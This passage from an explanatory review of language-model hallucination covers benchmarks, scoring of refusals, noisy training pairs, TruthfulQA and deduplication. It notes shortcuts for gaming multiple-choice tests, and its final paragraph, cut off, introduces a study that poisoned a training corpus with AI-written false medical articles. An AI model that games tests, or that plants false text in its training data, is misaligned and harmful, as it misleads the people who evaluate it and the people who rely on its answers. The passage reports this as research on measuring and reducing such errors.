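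Judge models and other automatic detectors still make many mistakes on difficult cases. In 2025, the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62% on a set of challenging summaries with human labels, where guessing would give 50%. The software company Vectara had tracked models' hallucination rates since 2023 using a detection model called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes FaithJudge, which the team built to address the limits of such detectors. FaithJudge gives a judge model examples that people have already annotated.

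Test material also becomes less useful over time. Vectara replaced its original collection of texts with a larger and harder one after the top models' scores had become close together.

### Scoring a text against the world

A factuality test requires facts established in advance. The simplest kind is a closed-book test, in which a model answers short questions without a source or a search tool. A grader, now usually another model, compares each response with the known correct answer.

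*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has 1,000 such questions. Google built it to fix flaws in SimpleQA, a 2024 test from OpenAI. Some of the original's reference answers were wrong, and its questions came from a narrow range of documents and covered certain topics too heavily.

A score on this test does not show how often a model errs in everyday use. *SimpleQA Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that the creators chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and later filtered some of them to be difficult for three newer models. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on some of the test material.

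Longer answers need another method, because a biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. If $A$ is the set of claims in a text and $K$ is the body of knowledge used for checking, the score is the share of claims that $K$ supports:

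$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[\,K \text{ supports } a\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less and keeping to safe statements. A claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention also counts the same as one it refutes.

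### One summary with two scores

Splitting a text into claims works for faithfulness too, with the source in place of Wikipedia. The tourist leaflet about the Forth Bridge, which swaps the opening dates of the two bridges, shows how far the results can differ. Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> The Forth Bridge, a World Heritage Site, carries trains across the Firth of Forth. It opened in 1890.

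| Atomic claim | Does the leaflet support it? | Do historical records support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a World Heritage Site | No | Yes |
| The bridge carries trains | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge crosses the Firth of Forth | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1890 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **50%** | **100%** |

A summary that copied the leaflet's account of the trains, the Firth and both dates would get the opposite scores, 100% for faithfulness and 50% for factuality.

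The other methods would also give different results for the date. An entailment classifier should label "It opened in 1890" as contradicting the leaflet. A question-answering check on when the Forth Bridge opened would return 1890 from the summary and 1964 from the leaflet. A closed-book test with the same question would mark 1890 as correct. Simple word matching would miss the conflict, because "1890" does appear in the leaflet, beside the wrong bridge.

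The percentages also depend on how the evaluator divides the text into claims. Counting "carries trains across the Firth of Forth" as one claim instead of two lowers the summary's faithfulness score from 50% to 33%.

### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

Some experiments create this kind of conflict on purpose. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that came with a passage containing the answer. They replaced the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. A model that read the passage should give the substitute, while the original answer could come only from its weights. They summarised the results as

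$$\text{memorisation ratio}=\frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers}+\text{substitute answers}}.$$

Models often gave the original answer even when the passage had been altered to give a different one. Longpre and colleagues treated this as hallucination. They found that adding altered passages to the training data made models rely more on the passage and improved performance on unfamiliar datasets by 4 to 7%.

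By the standard of factuality, though, the original answer is correct and the substitute is wrong. Which answer a user wants depends on why the passage and the model's stored answer disagree. The model should follow a passage reporting that a country elected a new president last week, because its stored answer is out of date. But the stored answer may well be better than one from a carelessly written web page.

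Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *FaithEval*, which has about 4,900 problems. Some of its passages contradict well-known facts, some contradict one another, and some lack the answer. Even leading models often failed to stick to the passages, and larger models were not reliably better at it. When a passage contradicts a well-known fact, a model that answers with the fact loses points, although the same answer would earn points on a closed-book test. A low score on these problems can therefore come from a model that knows a great deal but relies on that knowledge instead of the passage.

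### Answering, guessing and declining

Closed-book scores also depend on how "I don't know" answers are counted. For example, two models might take the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 60 right. The second declines 50 and gets 45 of the rest right.

| Measure | Answers everything | Declines half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| F1 score | 60% | 60% |
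| Net score | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so wrong answers and refusals count the same. For SimpleQA Verified, Google prefers the F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. The models rank equally on F1 here, although one produced eight times as many false answers.

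Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a net score and a hallucination rate with its AA-Omniscience test. The net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and leaves a refusal at zero. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. The rate shows how often a model answers incorrectly when it lacks the answer, but it does not measure how often the model lacks the answer.

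Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The Claude models' accuracy was low partly because they declined so many questions, which many users would prefer to a wrong answer.

On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy a fairer measure of what models know, but the results no longer show how often those models would fabricate an answer if they hadn't been told to guess. Scores that ignore refusals may also encourage developers to build models that guess.

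### Where the leading models stood in 2026

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score in the closed-book ranking of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. On its Max setting, it scored 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered roughly 12% incorrectly. The remaining 9% or so would be refusals and partial answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't answer correctly, would therefore be around 57%.

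The ranking by hallucination rate is very different. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4% each. Next came LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. It can't store nearly as many facts as the leading models, so its low rate is presumably due to declining to answer. Someone choosing a model to answer questions without a search tool would want to look at accuracy as well as hallucination rate. The overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the two as separate components and gives accuracy twice the weight.

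The test has 3,000 open-answer questions, most of them private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost identical on average, which suggests that leaked questions have not distorted the ranking much. Scores from different versions are not comparable because version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy.

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the judge for this test from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, and changed the judges for two other tests. Most models' scores on the company's overall index moved by less than a point, though one model gained 2.7 points. Small differences between models on such a ranking may therefore come from the choice of judge.

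The most direct comparison for source-grounding comes from the FACTS suite, for which Google DeepMind (2025) published results in December 2025. The suite tests the same models on grounding in a document and on closed-book ("parametric") questions. The results for the four models with the highest overall scores are below.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
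| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The two rankings differ. Gemini 3 Pro came first by a wide margin on the closed-book questions, but on grounding it was about level with GPT-5, which came last of the four on the closed-book questions. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, closed-book accuracy rose by 13 percentage points while the grounding score fell by 5, more than the margin of error of about 2 points on each grounding score. The fall may not reflect more unsupported statements, because the judges also disqualify responses that fail to do what the user asked.

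All four models are at least a generation old, so the FACTS results cannot show how Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would rank on grounding. Some newer tests check faithfulness as part of longer professional tasks. One, run by Artificial Analysis with the legal software company Harvey, has 120 legal assignments. Three judges compare each piece of work with its source documents, and a judge who finds a material hallucination gives the work no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A plain count of unsupported claims would not separate errors that matter from those that don't.

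## Training examples whose target text goes beyond its source

The oldest form of the noisy-data explanation concerns datasets that pair a source with a reference. A dataset may need hundreds of thousands of pairs, so its builders often collect texts that already appear together instead of paying people to write new ones. WikiBio is a typical case. Each source is the infobox of a Wikipedia biography (the panel of names, dates and places beside the text), and the reference is the article's first sentence. Nobody wrote that sentence to summarise the infobox, so the two often contain different facts.

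The Wikipedia infobox for Michael Dahlquist gives his dates and places of birth and death and lists him as a drummer. The article's first sentence, which serves as the reference text, adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the infobox doesn't mention. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked crowd workers whether references like this one contained only information that a reader could infer from the infobox. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote 62% of the references contained more than that. This figure is approximate because agreement was only fair, as the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader could infer.

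Other datasets have the same problem, called source-reference divergence. About three-quarters of the BBC reference summaries in XSum contain unsupported material. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) checked 300 news headlines from the Gigaword dataset and found that 35% required facts missing from the source text. One headline gave Thursday as the day businesses could get new Microsoft software, but the source text didn't include the day.

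### Why training rewards the extra detail

A small calculation shows how such pairs lead to hallucination. Suppose a share $q$ of the references add an unsupported detail, such as the name of a musician's band, and nothing in the infobox predicts which references do so. If a model adds such a detail with probability $p$, its average loss on this choice is

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

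$$-\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=q.$$

The best-fitting model therefore adds unsupported details exactly as often as the references do. With WikiBio's share of 62%, the loss is about 0.66 when the model adds a detail 62% of the time and 1.88 when it does so 5% of the time, so training would push the second model towards adding details more often. As Kang and Hashimoto point out, a model that gives zero probability to even one reference has an infinite loss, so it must give some probability to the bad references too. In their sample of headlines, those with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, which means much of the loss came from details the model had no way to predict.

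The model must also choose which band to name. If the infobox leaves 100 bands equally likely, the best-fitting model gives each a probability of 1% and names the wrong one 99 times in 100. Training on thousands of true sentences like the one about Silkworm produces a model that makes false statements about other musicians. A model that learned a musician's band in pretraining would do better.

The result assumes that nothing in the source predicts the additions. If only articles about footballers contained them, the model could learn to add details only about footballers. The result also assumes that the model samples from its full probabilities. With greedy decoding, the model would add a detail to every output when $q$ is 62% and to none when $q$ is 35%. Real models spread the choice over several tokens, so the switch from none to all would be less abrupt, but the rate of hallucination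 can still be well above or below the rate in the data.

### Conversations, where additions are part of the task

Divergence in WikiBio is an accident of how its builders collected the pairs. An editor could delete "Silkworm" from the reference and still have a good description of the infobox. In other tasks, the output is supposed to contain content that isn't in the input. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates tasks whose input contains everything the output needs, such as translation, from open-ended ones such as storytelling and dialogue. Removing every unsupported statement from a set of training conversations would also change the kind of conversation the model learns to hold.

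*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which crowd workers chatted about a topic using a supplied passage. Two linguists read 200 replies from each dataset and labelled a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not fully support it, even if it was true. More than 60% of the replies in every dataset were fully or partly hallucinated. In a sample of 4,000 replies from one of the datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, non-expert annotators labelled 74% as fully or partly hallucinated.

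More than half of the hallucinations in each dataset were expressions of opinions, feelings or personal experiences rather than false claims about the world. In one conversation, a worker who had received a definition of surfing replied, "I absolutely love to surf". The worker may well have loved surfing, but a chatbot that copies the reply makes a false claim about itself.

The linguists also labelled replies from three models fine-tuned on each dataset: GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from 2019; DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately; and CTRL, which adds control tokens to GPT-2 to steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table shows the percentage of replies with any hallucination.

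| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 clearly amplified the rate in its training data, by 15 to 19 percentage points, but CTRL did not. On two of the datasets, CTRL's rate was within about a point of the crowd workers' rate, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 200 replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its rate was far lower, but 42% of its replies were faithful but uncooperative. Many of these copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other speaker had said.

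A model that matched its training data perfectly would hallucinate about as often as the crowd workers did, so the increase for GPT-2 needs another explanation. Dziri and colleagues suggested exposure bias, the training loss, the decoding method and behavior learned in pretraining as possible causes, but they didn't test any of them.

The decoding method is a plausible candidate, though perhaps not for the reason they gave, that sampling might lead to hallucination. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 0.6. In the toy calculation with a share of 62%, adding a detail would fill this set by itself, so the model would add one every time. Less randomness would then mean more hallucination. Running the same models with full sampling would show whether this happened.

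### Rewriting and filtering the references

If divergent references cause hallucination, a model trained on corrected ones should hallucinate less. ToTTo, a dataset with over 120,000 training examples that each pair a Wikipedia table with a one-sentence description, provides a partial test. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built it from existing Wikipedia sentences. Annotators highlighted the table cells that supported each sentence, deleted whatever the table did not support, replaced unclear pronouns with names and corrected the grammar. One original sentence said that an athlete was selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The table did not mention the German title, so the final version reads "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

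Human judges found 93.6% of these references faithful. They then judged 500 sentences from each of the two best models, which differed only in their pretraining text, and found 76.2% and 73.6% faithful. If the models had only reproduced the divergence in their training data, about 6% of their sentences would have been unfaithful, rather than about 25%. Divergent references therefore can't be the only cause of hallucination. Parikh and colleagues did not compare these models with ones trained on the unedited sentences, so divergent references may still be a major cause.

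Some target text also went beyond the input the models received. This input was only the highlighted cells, with their headings and the page and section titles, because the models did much worse when given the whole table. One reference stated that the 1956 motorcycle season consisted of six grand prix races. The annotators could find that number by counting rows, but the model wrote "eight". *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that ToTTo's inputs often have problems, and earlier work had found that annotators did not always highlight the cells a sentence needed. Some of the hallucinations that Ji and colleagues' survey attributes to training and modelling may therefore still come from the source-target pairs.

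*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct comparison, using conversations. Crowd workers edited part of Wizard of Wikipedia so that every reply either used only information from its passage or acknowledged that the passage had no answer. They changed 85% of the replies from the speaker who supplied information. In the edited version, the speaker who loved to surf explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then offers a fact about surfing.

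T5, a pretrained Transformer, hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original conversations and in 23.2% after training on the edited ones (FaithDial), although the edited set was only a third of the size. Training on FaithDial also helped on another dataset, TopicalChat, where T5 hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself. Human judges read 200 replies from each model to produce these figures. The results are good evidence that the target replies used in training affect how often a model hallucinates, but the remaining 23.2% is about four times the 5.6% rate in FaithDial itself. An automatic classifier trained on the same edited conversations flagged only 4.3% of the model's replies, so a developer relying on it would have greatly underestimated how often the model hallucinated.

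Filtering examples takes less human work than rewriting them. Kang and Hashimoto filtered by training loss, since headlines with unsupported facts tended to have a high loss. They first trained a model on all the data, then continued training while ignoring the 60% of examples with the highest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. The filtered model scored 3.79 on average, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the original human headlines. Part of this gain may come from decoding, because the filtered model also discarded its own less probable headlines.

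The same filter worked less well on conversations. In the FaithDial experiments, it reduced T5's hallucination rate on the original data from 55.8% to 42.5%, whereas rewriting the data reduced it to 23.2%. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) suggests one reason the method can fail. In its datasets for summarising and simplifying text, clean and noisy examples differed only marginally in loss, so a loss cut-off could not separate them. Filtering out whole examples also discards the supported parts of their references.

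Developers may not notice that their training data needs cleaning, because the usual scores can improve as the data gets worse. Cao and colleagues split XSum's training set into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, then trained models on different mixtures of the same total size. With more noisy pairs, the models produced fewer factual entities but got higher ROUGE scores, since the test references also contain unsupported details. Dhingra and colleagues found a similar effect with BLEU, another score based on shared words. BLEU gave a higher score to a sentence that falsely said Dahlquist was in the Grateful Dead than to one that correctly said he was from Seattle, because the false sentence shared more words with the reference.

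Bad reference texts can also teach a model to leave things out. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) took a dataset of restaurant descriptions and corrected each list of attributes, such as price and location, to match the description that a person had written. Training on the corrected data cut their main system's error rate from 4.27% to 0.12% of attributes. Almost all of the original errors were omissions, and the rate of added attributes barely changed, from 0.14% to 0.10%. The experiment shows that models pick up flaws in their training pairs, but it is weak evidence that those flaws cause fabrication.

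### Mismatched sentences in translation data

Researchers can also add errors to clean data to study their effects. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 mismatched pairs, each a German sentence and an unrelated English one, to 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. The mismatched pairs made up about 12% of the total. Such mismatches are plausible in real datasets because developers often use automatic tools to match sentences from the web.

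They trained a separate model on each of four patterns of mismatch and examined translations of 21 test sentences by hand. For three of the patterns, the table shows how many translations had lost their connection with the source. For the pattern in the last row, it counts only translations that got stuck repeating phrases.

| Added pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
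| Different sources, different targets | 7 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Different sources, a few repeated targets | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| A few repeated sources, different targets | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

The kind of mismatch affected the kind of hallucination. When many sources shared a few wrong targets, the model often copied one of those targets word for word, even for a source it had never seen. It translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When a few sources had a thousand different wrong targets each, the model produced repetitive phrases about the United States. The high count is less surprising here because the test sentences had also appeared with wrong targets in training. In the fourth pattern, the same 21 wrong pairs appeared 1,000 times each, and the model memorised them.

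This is the clearest causal evidence for the data explanation, because the added pairs were the main change and the model without them produced no such translations. Its weakness is that the test set had only 21 sentences, chosen from the same body of text as the noise. BLEU scores barely changed on the ordinary test set. For German to English, they were 33.7 without noise and 33.3 to 34.0 with it.

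The errors can also spread to later models, because developers sometimes train a second translation model on the first one's output instead of on human translations. Raunak and colleagues automatically estimated the number of likely hallucinations in both kinds of training data. They found 41 in the original human translations, 120 in translations of the same sentences by the model trained without added noise, and 688 in translations by the model trained on repeated wrong targets.

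### What carries over to chatbots

Most of a chatbot's training is pretraining, which has no separate sources and references. A web page is a single text, and each sentence usually adds new information, so a biography that names a drummer's band in its second sentence is not a faulty training example. The model still learns to supply such details about as often as writers do, as in the toy calculation, but it isn't restricted to one infobox. The band may appear on many other pages in the training data, and the model may be able to name it correctly. Whether a detail is correct therefore depends on what the model has learned elsewhere, and pretraining has no equivalent of WikiBio's 62%.

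Developers also use pairs of source and target texts when they fine-tune a chatbot to work from documents. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning with general-purpose models. They paired doctors' notes on a hospital stay with the summaries the doctors had written for patients. The summaries often contained facts missing from the notes, since a doctor may know things that nobody wrote down. Two annotators with medical training marked the unsupported facts in 100 summaries, and the researchers made a cleaned version by removing or replacing those facts.

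The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after fine-tuning on the 100 original examples and 1.55 after fine-tuning on the cleaned ones. It left out about as many key facts in both cases. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations with five original examples in its prompt, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. The original examples seem to have made GPT-4 hallucinate more than it did without examples, which suggests that examples in a prompt can increase hallucination without any change to the model's weights. Each average covers only 20 summaries that varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

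The same problem can arise in training models to answer from retrieved documents. The source is then a question and the pages a search tool found, and the reference is a good answer. Suppose the search tool returns only Dahlquist's infobox, but the person writing the training answer also mentions Silkworm. The model then learns to add a band when the pages don't name one. It might correctly recall a famous musician's band from pretraining but invent one for an obscure musician.

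Fine-tuning can also be a remedy. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models to resist hallucination when they answer from retrieved documents. The FaithDial experiments suggest that examples of admitting ignorance help. Human judges found that the best model trained on the edited conversations responded appropriately to 83% of questions that the passage could not answer, compared with 33% for a model trained on the original conversations. But the two models also used different training methods, so the edited replies may not account for the whole difference.

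*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes and remedies, still lists poor training data as a cause and recommends fine-tuning on fact-checked, high-quality data. This makes sense for a chatbot that answers from memory. But if the chatbot works from documents, a fact-check would miss the kind of error that makes WikiBio a bad training set. Dahlquist did play in Silkworm, so the reference would pass, and the model would still learn to name bands that its source doesn't mention. The developer has to check each training answer against the documents the model will be given.

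## False and repeated statements in web text

For pretraining text, which has no separate source to compare it with, the noisy-data explanation is that models state falsehoods because people have written them on the web. Zhang and colleagues note that developers collect trillions of tokens of this text automatically, which makes fabricated, outdated or biased passages hard to remove. Nobody could check it all by hand, since someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 5,000 years to read a single trillion tokens.

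### Questions that invite a popular mistake

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) named these errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that the model's training text makes likely, and built a test for them. They contrasted them with failures to learn, such as when GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, multiplied 1241 by 123 and answered 14,812 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that fits its training text better should make fewer mistakes like this. But GPT-3 also answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which many people believe. A better fit to web text could make that answer more likely, so Lin and colleagues predicted that larger models would do worse on such questions.

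For TruthfulQA, Lin et al. wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. They tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is true. A separate score records whether the answer is informative. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain their mistakes.

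A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of that person's answers were both true and informative. The table shows GPT-3's results at four sizes, measured by number of weights. Most rows use a standard question-and-answer prompt, and the last two use prompts that encouraged the largest model to be either more truthful or less truthful.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | True and informative |
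|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

As predicted, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers. But many of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Larger models gave informative answers more often, but most of the additional ones were false.

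Lin and colleagues kept more than half of the questions because the largest model got them wrong, which also put that model at a disadvantage. On the 380 questions they had not tried on it, its average truth score was 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the smallest version. Most of the gap therefore remained, although the largest model did slightly better than the second largest, which scored 0.26.

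Odd wording might have confused the models, so Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these.
- They paraphrased the original questions, and the scores barely changed.
- They tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, similar models that had played no part in choosing the questions. The larger ones again did worse.

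These results make it likely that the models learned the misconceptions from their training text. The evidence is indirect, though, because it does not include counts of how often each false claim appears in that text.

### Scores since 2021, and shortcuts in the test

In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues reported better results for several newer models, including InstructGPT, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, and WebGPT, a GPT-3 with a search engine. Unlike the earlier models, the largest of these did better than their smaller versions. But a straight-line projection for InstructGPT on a multiple-choice version of the test reached only 48% at $10^{20}$ weights. Lin and colleagues expected faster improvement than that.

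Improvement came much faster. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version. They also reported that base models, which have had only pretraining, now seemed to improve with size. This second finding matters more for the data explanation than Claude's record score. Popular misconceptions are still on the web, so a closer fit to web text evidently doesn't have to make a model repeat them more often.

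These newer results come from multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by reading only the options. The original multiple-choice format listed one correct answer with several wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer, so a model can rule out both. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions.

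The revised version offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and took this as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five. It is more persuasive that the models' relative performance was very similar on the two versions.

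Even with two options, the wording can reveal which answer is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how many negations it contains. Without seeing the questions, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation was by far the most useful feature, which makes sense for a test about myths, where the true answer is often "No, it doesn't". The researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to this pattern, leaving 476 of the 790. They found a much stronger cue in part of HaluEval, another hallucination test, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

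Shortcuts like these cannot explain the 2021 results in the table, because the models wrote their own answers in those tests. But they make it harder to tell how much of the later improvement comes from greater truthfulness. Evans and colleagues add that developers may have fine-tuned their models to do well on TruthfulQA or on questions inspired by it.

### How a model can give true answers after training on false text

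A model learns how likely a statement is in a particular context, and misconceptions are more common in some contexts than in others. Let $c$ be the prompt and $s$ a kind of text, such as a forum post or a medical page. If the model's predictions depend on which kind of text the prompt resembles, the probability of a false answer is

$$p(\text{false}\mid c)=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,p(\text{false}\mid s).$$

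Suppose that 70% of forum posts about cracking knuckles say it causes arthritis, but only 2% of medical pages do. If the prompt is 60% likely to belong to a forum and 40% likely to belong to a medical page, the model gives the false answer about 43% of the time. If the prompt is 95% likely to belong to a medical page, the figure drops to about 5%. The training data and the weights are the same in both cases.

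GPT-3's results fit this account only partly. The "helpful" prompt reduced its false answers from about 80% to 42% with no further training, so the corpus alone did not determine how often it repeated misconceptions. But most of the improvement came from answers that avoided the question, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Evans and colleagues found that base models scored well below chat models that did about as well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it is unlikely to have supplied the correct answer to every popular myth. It is more plausible that the base model had already learned both the myth and the correction, and that fine-tuning made the correction a more likely reply. Larger base models may also be better at separating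 reliable kinds of text from unreliable ones. That would explain why their scores stopped falling as size increased, but the trend alone does not show it.

### Text that appears many times

Huang and colleagues list duplication bias alongside misinformation as a flaw in web text. They argue that repeated passages make a model memorise more and generalise less, and that it then reproduces those passages where they don't belong. The first claim has good experimental support.

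Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four common datasets for whole documents that were nearly identical and, separately, for any run of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. Near-duplicates made up 3% of the documents in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, often because several sites had published the same story. One 61-word passage of wedding-design advertising appeared 61,036 times in C4. Much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates.

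They then trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and two on versions that were each deduplicated by one of the two methods. After one pass through the training data, each model wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. In the first model's output, 1.9% of the tokens belonged to sequences of at least 50 tokens copied from C4, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text overall, and sometimes made them better.

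*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same three models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation. It also suggested that no practical method catches every duplicate, because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

None of this shows that repetition makes a model generate false statements. Lee and colleagues measured copying and prediction, not factual accuracy, and they counted a copied advertisement the same as a copied quotation from a public figure. They also warned that answering questions without a source requires memorisation, so removing repeated text could have drawbacks they had not investigated.

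Huang and colleagues use an invented example to explain how memorisation leads to hallucination. The training data repeats a sentence listing apples, watermelon, cherries and strawberries as the most common red fruits. When a user asks for red fruits other than apples, the model recites the whole list. The reply ignores the user's instruction, but it doesn't state a falsehood about fruit. Under their own scheme it is a faithfulness error, so even if models behave this way, the example doesn't connect duplication with factual errors.

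Duplication could also cause hallucinations more directly. In the earlier example, one text in ten named Toronto as the capital of Canada, so the best-fitting model gave Toronto a probability of 10%. Suppose those texts are web pages and 20 other websites copy the mistaken one. Then 21 of the 30 pages name Toronto and the probability rises to 70%, although nobody has provided new evidence. Copies of a correct page would lower the probability instead, so whether duplication makes a model less accurate depends on which claims people copy.

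The translation experiments by Raunak and colleagues come closest to testing this, since their models often reproduced a wrong sentence that had appeared many times in training. But the repeated text was already wrong, so the result cannot show how repetition affects a model trained on ordinary web pages. Researchers could test that by training models on C4 with and without its duplicates, as Lee and colleagues did, and then asking them factual questions.

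Developers have mostly adopted deduplication for reasons other than reducing hallucination. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper about an open language model, found that nearly every larger model whose data was publicly described in enough detail had used some form of deduplication. The paper recommends it for any model in practical use, mainly because it reduces leaks of training text. Models trained on deduplicated data still make factual errors, so duplication can't be the main cause unless the remaining duplicates cause most of the errors.

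### Adding false medical articles on purpose

Researchers can rarely tell how much a particular falsehood in ordinary web text contributed to a model's answers, but they can measure the effect of false text by adding a known amount of it. Alber and colleagues did this in a study led by neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone and published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They added false articles written by an AI system to The Pile, a public training collection that includes medical literature.

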